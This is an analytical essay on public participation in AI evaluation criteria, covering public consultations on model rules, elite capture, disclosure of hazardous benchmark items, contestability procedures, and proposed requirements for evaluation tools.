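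In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used the same study to collect criteria directly. For each prompt, participants rated six criteria for a good answer and could write their own. After cleaning the data, the researchers had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. They published the full collection, including conflicting criteria, and a short version with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. They warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views among the participants. One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full collection has one criterion that the model should include relevant Islamic context and another that it should leave out religious commentary unless the user wants it, but the short version has neither.

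Ranking ready-made answers also limits what people can express. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports a study of 15,000 people in five countries, whose preferences varied substantially more than the answers of 21 leading models. If the answers on offer are much alike, someone who wants a different kind can only pick the least bad. Deliberately generating dissimilar answers helped models learn the range of people's preferences. In 2025, OpenAI similarly had a model write answers from several points of view.

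| Exercise | What participants did | Who decided the outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of AI risks (2023) | Ranked concerns and added their own | OpenAI | A written reply |
| Public constitution (2024) | Proposed principles and voted on them | Researchers, using a voting rule they had chosen | A research model |
| Model Spec consultation (2025) | Ranked answers and gave reasons | OpenAI's internal review | Some changes to the Model Spec |
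| CoVal (2026) | Rated criteria and wrote their own | Researchers | A public dataset |

None of these exercises let participants change a criterion against a company's wishes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the same arrangement. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and members of the public can send feedback, which OpenAI credits with many changes, but staff from several departments approve the final text. The four exercises also didn't let participants set a capability threshold. Schuett and colleagues consulted the public on thresholds alongside their expert survey, but they did this for research rather than to set one.

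### Participation as decoration

Branford and Kraft consider attempts to diversify benchmarking to be largely lip service. They worry that institutions will invite marginalised communities to take part in order to improve a score, reach new markets or strengthen a claim that their system works for everyone, while ignoring the communities' own standards of success. Communities that take part on those terms experience what Young calls powerlessness.

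OpenAI's 2025 consultation changed some rules. But OpenAI chose the prompts, and said it would be less likely to adopt a change the higher the rule stood in the Spec's hierarchy. The public therefore had the least influence over the strictest rules, which matter most to safety. OpenAI may have good reasons for this, since those rules are meant to prevent catastrophes and physical harm.

Public participation is less likely to be merely symbolic if the organiser announces in advance which results would lead to which changes. In 2023, for example, OpenAI promised only to consider the findings and reply, which it could do whatever the participants said. It could have promised to build a test of over-reliance if participants ranked that concern first.

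A consultation can be useful even when participants have no power over the decision. The top five statements in 2023 came from people outside the organising team, and a developer could learn from them. The objection to such consultations is strongest when a company cites one as evidence that the public approved its rules.

### Who gets into the room

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò uses the term "elite capture" for when the better-placed members of a group take control of resources or attention meant for the whole group. He points out that the members of a marginalised group who reach a university seminar or a company's meeting room have usually had advantages that others lack. If everyone else there defers to them, the rest of the group may gain nothing. The people who run a forum may learn little about what a homeless gay teenager needs from its filter by asking a gay lawyer.

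All the exercises with named companies filtered participants for practical reasons, but each filter probably favoured people with more education, free time or contact with technology. For its discussion with OpenAI, the Collective Intelligence Project contacted the first few people who had expressed interest, checked that they were serious, and chose six. Huang and colleagues excluded anyone who had never read about generative AI or talked about it with family or friends, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. They cite a survey from March 2023 in which only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it. OpenAI's participants had to be able to read English.

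Organisers can reduce capture by choosing people at random, paying them and translating the material. Táíwò more ambitiously wants people to focus more on what they can build for those outside the room and less on who speaks inside it. By that standard, a panel of well-paid gay professionals that got the forum's filter fixed for everyone would have done better than a perfectly representative panel that the forum ignored.

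Elite capture is also a poor reason to consult nobody. The developer's staff would then make the decision themselves, and they are usually more privileged than any of the people they might have consulted.

### Expertise and secrecy

Participants sometimes ask for things a model can't do. Huang and colleagues removed the principle that an AI should report illegal activity, because their model had no means of reporting anything. One man found out only during the discussion with OpenAI that a chatbot generally doesn't learn from its conversations with him.

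A short explanation can correct mistakes like these, but helping people weigh one principle against another is harder. OpenAI notes, for instance, that its participants could favour allowing erotica without having to consider children's safety. A citizens' assembly whose members hear from experts and discuss the trade-offs for several days would do this better than a survey, but would cost much more per person.

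Organisers can also mistake an unwelcome suggestion for an ignorant one. The Collective Intelligence Project deleted a statement that humankind shouldn't be "dabbling in AI" at all because it considered the statement impossible to act on, although a company could act on it by not building AI. The deletion shows how much power a moderator has over what the public can say.

Publishing every question in a test of knowledge about toxins might help a poisoner, and the next model might learn the answers in training. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes four levels of disclosure for such material: full publication, publication with the dangerous details removed, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. Even when researchers delay release, they must say that they are withholding something and why.

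Under this proposal, a committee that includes someone independent of the study decides what to withhold. It has to describe who could misuse the material and how, estimate the harm, consider whether removing details would be enough, choose a level of disclosure, and set a date or condition for revisiting the decision. Its members sign a public record of the restriction. Someone who thinks the restriction is too broad can demand a second review by a new committee in which at least half the members took no part in the first decision.

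A developer could therefore keep its toxin questions secret and still publish the pass mark, the number of questions and the harm it wants to prevent. With that information, the public could debate how much risk to accept, but it would have to rely on the vetted outsiders to judge whether the questions are any good.

### Majorities and the people most affected

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the public drafting of a constitution involves a kind of majority rule. This is overstated, because Huang and colleagues' scoring rule kept the larger group from imposing a principle that the smaller one disliked. But their groups consisted of people who voted alike on many questions, so the rule does not protect people who differ from the rest of their group on only one.

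Suppose 650 people in group A and 350 in group B vote on the principle that a chatbot should describe pictures in a single sentence. Agreement is 95% in A and 80% in B. The principle's score is the product of these two rates, 0.76, so it passes. All 20 blind participants are among B's 70 dissenters. They depend on these descriptions and want more detail. If the organisers had counted blind people as a third group, the score would have been zero.

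Multiplying each group's share of support gives every group something close to a veto, so someone has to decide which groups count separately. Adding groups also quickly makes agreement much harder. With ten groups, a principle that 95% of each group supported would score only 0.60 and fail.

A milder protection would let the affected people send a principle back with their reasons and require the organisers to reconsider it. The blind participants might not think of this problem until a chatbot gives them a useless description, so they need to be able to object after the vote as well as before it.

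### What it takes to contest a criterion

Contestability has five parts:

- Published criteria. People can read the rule that a tester applied, along with the result.
- Recorded versions. They can find out what the rule was on a given date, what changed and why.
- Standing to object. The procedure accepts objections from people whom the criterion affects, even if they aren't customers, researchers or members of the organisation.
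- A duty to answer. The people responsible for the criterion have to reply by a deadline, with reasons.
- An authority able to order a change. Someone other than the criterion's authors can decide the dispute, and the authors have to comply.

Longino's conditions for an objective community cover much of the same ground, but they don't include an authority that can order a change.

Existing criteria usually have some of the features that would let the public contest them. Jigsaw published a definition of toxicity for Perspective API but gave users no version numbers. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, revises it in public and accepts feedback from anyone. However, in its account of the process, OpenAI doesn't mention a duty to answer objections or an outside body that could order a change.

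### One disputed label

Suppose a benchmark includes a prompt from someone who injects heroin and wants to avoid infections. A chatbot recommends sterile needles and explains where to get them. The benchmark labels the answer unsafe, and a charity that runs a needle exchange objects.

1. The charity looks up the published rule, which says that advice on using illegal drugs is unsafe. The raters applied it by two votes to one.
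2. The version record shows that the rule used to have an exception for medical advice. The maintainers removed it last year without giving a reason.
3. The charity has standing because its clients ask chatbots questions like this one. It doesn't have to buy or build AI systems.
4. The maintainers have 30 days to answer. They reply that some chatbots had passed off recipes for drugs as medical advice, and the old exception let them through.
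5. An independent panel hears the charity, the maintainers and a parents' group that wants to keep the rule. It orders a narrower exception, for advice that only reduces the risk of infection or overdose. The maintainers publish a new version and recalculate every score.

The change could affect much more than one label, and could even reverse the ranking of two chatbots. Suppose chatbot A had failed 40 of the benchmark's prompts about drugs, 24 of them because of advice that the new exception allows. Chatbot B had failed 30, only 2 of them for that reason. With the exception, A has 16 failures and B has 28, so A now ranks ahead of B. Without a version record, a buyer couldn't tell whether A had improved or the rule had changed.

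The maintainers' duty to answer and the panel's power to make binding decisions matter too. Without that duty, the charity might never have heard about the disguised recipes, which any sensible exception has to exclude. If the panel could only advise, the maintainers could have kept the rule anyway. The panel's decision still depends on values, because the parents' group may understand all the facts about infections but think a chatbot should never appear to condone heroin.

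Companies could also capture the procedure. A's developer gains more from the new exception than the charity does, and it can afford better lawyers. Companies that want higher scores might soon file most of the objections. The panel could require objectors to disclose who pays them and offer free help to people with little money, but it would probably still hear more from companies than from people who inject heroin.

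### Proposals and how far people have adopted them

Hartmann and colleagues drew up ten requirements for a successor to Perspective API. They think seven of these apply to any measuring tool that a research field depends on.

| Requirement | What the people responsible for the tool should do |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Record the model, data and metric behind each result, with a permanent version number |
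| Validity | State what the tool measures, and where it stops being a good measure |
| Context | Take into account who is speaking, about whom, and what came before |
| Uncertainty | Make the score reflect how far people agree |
| Languages | Test each language separately and report the results |
| Independence | Keep the tool open-source and separate from vendors and from the systems it grades |
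| Transparency | Let outsiders audit the model, the training data and the instructions to raters |
| Legitimacy | Define the construct with affected communities and preserve their disagreements |
| Accountability | Have independent auditors check the tool continuously, and publish the faults and the repairs |
| Sustainability | Spread the funding, so that the tool survives if one funder leaves |

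Some organisations already do some of this. EleutherAI, a research group, gives each task in its widely used evaluation software a version number and raises it whenever a change would make old and new results incomparable. In 2022 Meta handed Dynabench, its platform for building benchmarks, to MLCommons instead of closing it. Hartmann and colleagues regard MLCommons as a model of independence, accountability and sustainable funding, though they may be too generous about accountability, because MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark had no public comment period. Hartmann and colleagues also found no available toxicity classifier that meets the requirements for both reproducibility and validity.

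Some of the requirements are hard to meet while protecting privacy. A tool that takes context into account needs personal data about speakers and the people they talk about, and publishing details about raters could expose them. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge they haven't tested a tool against their list. They also say that the list reflects researchers' priorities and that affected communities should check it. Those communities haven't yet reviewed the requirements for involving them.

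Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li propose something less demanding. They want designers to document the ethical risks in their choice of tasks, their standard of validity, and the benchmark's likely influence on later research. They also want conferences to give reviewers guidelines on these points and to publish lists of papers that handle them well. HELM's designers have documented their choice of tasks in this way. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, adopted a code of ethics in 2023, but the code concentrates on the uses of research and the treatment of human subjects.

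Such documentation wouldn't give anyone outside the design team a say, and Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li concede that nobody knows how ethics review of benchmarks affects what researchers do.

Navaie's disclosure levels are part of a set of eight norms for AI safety research. The norms require researchers to publish their plans and materials, report failures as well as successes, and make claims no stronger than the evidence. At least one outside team should try to disprove any major safety claim. The requirements are stricter when the stakes are higher. Someone exploring an idea need only label conjectures clearly, keep a list of uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest, but a claim that a developer uses to justify releasing a model normally has to meet all eight norms. Readers could report errors through a public channel, and the researchers' responses would stay on record.

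There is some evidence that the field needs this. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations in substance, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. With only ten papers, the true share with such a check could be as high as 28%. Navaie also tried a scoring scheme for the norms on eight well-known papers. A second person scored three of them and mostly agreed with the first scorer. This suggests that the scheme is usable, but it doesn't show that the scheme improves research.

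Navaie describes the norms as a proposal, not a validated intervention. A laboratory that adopted them alone would take on burdens that its competitors avoid, so Navaie wants conferences, funders and regulators to require them. The norms would make facts easier to contest than values. An outsider could use the records to show that a safety test had missed a failure, but the norms give no guidance on how many failures the public should accept.

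### Better criteria, or criteria that people accept

People may accept a criterion more readily because they had a say in it, even if it is no better than the one it replaced. A study therefore has to measure something besides approval to show that participation improves a criterion.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on a constitution written largely by the public and another on Anthropic's. The first model showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. This is good evidence that a public constitution can work at least as well as a company's. It is weaker evidence that public involvement caused the improvement, since the two constitutions differed in many ways and another team of experts might have written one with the same effect.

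Hitzig and colleagues tested whether the criteria in CoVal predict what people like. They had 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. The answer that scored higher on the crowd's criteria won a little over 60% of the comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers averaged the rankings for each prompt, the criteria correctly predicted the order of about 75% of the pairs. The criteria therefore capture some preferences that people share, including people who didn't write them. But a crowd can like a bad answer, and Hitzig and colleagues say that a higher score isn't always better. The 80% agreement with the Model Spec also measures approval.

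Researchers could test the effect of public participation directly by giving two teams the same job, such as writing a rule for identifying unsafe medical advice. One team would work alone, and the other would work with patients who could veto its rule. Doctors who didn't know which team wrote each rule would then count the dangerous answers it let through and the harmless ones it rejected. The researchers would also ask a separate group of patients to judge how fair the rules were, telling only half of these patients who wrote each one.

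If the patients' rule let through fewer dangerous answers than the other rule without rejecting more harmless ones, participation would have improved it. If the two rules did equally well, and only patients who knew who had written each one preferred the patients' rule, participation would have made the rule more acceptable but no more accurate. None of the studies above made this comparison. Patients could still claim a veto because they bear the risk, and the experiment couldn't show whether that claim was right.
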